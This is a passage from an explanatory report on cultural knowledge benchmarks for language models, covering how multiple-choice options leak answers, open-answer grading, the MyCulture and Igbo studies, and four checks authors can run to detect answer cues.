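Another of their experiments could help show what models do when they lack the answer. They deleted the correct answers to two of the five questions in each QuALITY group and allowed the model to reply "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still answered at least 87% of the questions whose correct answers had been deleted. In a cultural version, researchers could check which options a model chose for such questions. If it usually picked the remaining option closest to the country's name, it would probably be using that association as a fallback.

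### Questions without options

The country-name rule doesn't work on open questions because there are no options to choose from. A model can still answer by association, but a stereotype such as couscous for an Algerian picnic is then marked wrong. Open questions are harder to grade, though, because someone has to decide whether a freely worded answer is right.

In answer matching, a second model receives the question, the free answer and a reference answer, and judges whether the two answers mean the same thing. It doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself. In the test on MATH by Chandak and colleagues, even a matcher with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with the marking program, with a Scott's π of 0.97 against 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 with one.

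Chandak and colleagues also graded free answers by hand for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Recent matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Several models' rankings changed significantly from multiple choice, and running a benchmark cost no more. These results support free answers more strongly than a drop in scores would, because the study compared each format with an independent standard.

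But the method requires a question with one clear answer, or at least a complete list of acceptable ones. "What do families in Algeria do at the weekend?" has many good answers, and most of them would be marked wrong if the reference answer were "hiking". To address this, BLEnD accepts any answer on a list collected from local people, but such lists are never complete.

Some CulturalBench questions make no sense without their options. For example, if a question asks which practice is unusual in the Netherlands, almost anything could be a correct answer. Anyone converting the benchmark to open questions would have to drop or rewrite such questions, even though they are among the least likely to be solved by choosing the answer most associated with the country.

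The Igbo benchmark shows how much scores can depend on question format. Uzor and colleagues tested models on 59 of their questions, both as multiple choice and by asking for an explanation of two to four sentences. GPT-4o mini chose the correct option 87.0% of the time, but a native speaker rated only 2.3% of its explanations fully correct. The figures for Gemini 2.0 Flash were 97.2% and 26.0%. No other model had more than 4.5% of its explanations rated fully correct.

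Uzor and colleagues conclude that multiple choice rewards pattern matching. But the two tasks differ in more than format, since explaining a custom is harder than naming it. Only one person marked the explanations and gave each the same score for accuracy as for richness of detail, so an accurate but brief answer may have missed the top mark. Still, strict marking is unlikely to account for most of the gap, because the marker's main verdict on 93% of the answers to English prompts was that they were made up. A fairer comparison would ask for a short answer, such as the meaning of a kola nut that breaks into five parts, and mark only whether it was right.

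Automatic marking was much less reliable here than on MATH. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the other models' explanations, it agreed closely with the human marker on language quality, with a weighted kappa of 0.83. On cultural accuracy, kappa was below 0.12, and Gemini's scores were consistently too high. Grading an explanation is harder than matching a short answer to a reference, so answer matching may still work on cultural questions. But the 0.97 from mathematics can't be assumed to hold there without a new check against local people's judgements.

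### Removing only the preset combinations

Malaysian researchers have tried a compromise that a computer can still mark. Hew, Low and colleagues (2025), in *MyCulture*, wrote 1,326 questions in Malay and gave each one two forms. One question about traditional food lists four statements:

- I. Nasi lemak usually comes with sambal and egg.
- II. Satay originated in Thailand.
- III. People often make rendang for festivals.
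- IV. Traditional kuih (small cakes and sweets) are popular only in Sabah.

In the ordinary form, the options are "I, III", "I, II, III", "II, IV" and "I, III, IV", and the first is correct. In the form that Hew and colleagues call open-ended, the model has to identify which statements are true without a list of combinations, but it still doesn't have to produce any facts.

The combinations in this example reveal the answer. Statements I and III each appear in three of the four options, while II and IV each appear in two. Someone who knows nothing about Malaysian food could choose the two most frequent statements and get "I, III". Removing the combinations removes this convergence cue, which educators warn about, but the word "only" in statement IV is still a hint that the statement is false.

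Counting how often each numeral occurs might also work on CulturalBench's 142 items with combined options, where the country-name rule doesn't help. Authors who check such items should include this count.

With four statements, there are 15 ways to choose at least one, so a guesser is right 6.7% of the time. Other MyCulture questions ask the model to put events in order or to match items in pairs. For four items, Hew and colleagues calculate a chance of about 1.6% for ordering and 0.2% for matching. If every item must appear exactly once, those figures are too low for a sensible guesser. There are only 24 orders, and 24 ways to pair four items with four others, so chance is 4.2% in both cases.

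All 14 models did worse without the combinations, by between 17 and 43 points. Hew and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary multiple choice creates an illusion of competence. But as with true/false scoring, a single mistake now makes the whole item wrong, so scores would fall even if no model had been guessing. Measuring how much the combinations had helped would also require the accuracy on single statements.

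### Four checks before publication

An author who keeps the multiple-choice format can find out fairly cheaply how much the options give away. Four checks cover the main kinds of cue:

1. **The country-name rule.** Choose the option whose embedding is closest to that of the country's name. Repeat the run with the name of another country, drawn at random, to see whether the right name matters.
2. **The longest option.** Choose the option with the most characters, and divide the point equally if there is a tie.
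3. **A prompted model.** Give a strong language model the options without the question, once with the country's name and once without it.
4. **A trained classifier.** Divide the items into five parts, train a small model on the options and correct answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. Repeat until each part has served as the test.

The first two checks need no training and take minutes. The prompted model can use its general knowledge and compare the options in ways the author didn't think of. The classifier can learn habits of wording specific to the benchmark, which a prompted model may miss. All items about one country should go in the same part. Otherwise the classifier could learn "with the right hand or both hands" from one Malaysian item and use it on the other.

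If some items have three options and others four, as in ArabPref, chance accuracy is the average of 1/*k* over all items, where *k* is the number of options. For 1,227 items with four options, a rule that carries no information about the answer will usually score between 22.6% and 27.4%. A score well below that range is also a warning. If the longest option is right only 15% of the time, a test-taker can do better than chance by avoiding it.

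For the same reason, an author shouldn't delete all the items that a rule solves. The country-name rule solves 496 public CulturalBench items, many of them by luck. If all 496 were deleted, the option closest to the country's name would be wrong on every remaining item. Anyone who knew this could rule that option out and guess among the other three, for an expected score of 33%. Deleting about 252 of the solved items would lower the rule's accuracy to 25%. Rewriting their distractors instead would be better still, starting with the items where the correct option is much closer to the country's name than any other.

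After any such change, the author should run all four checks again and have local people confirm that the new distractors are wrong. The author should then publish the four scores and the chance score in the same table as the models' results.
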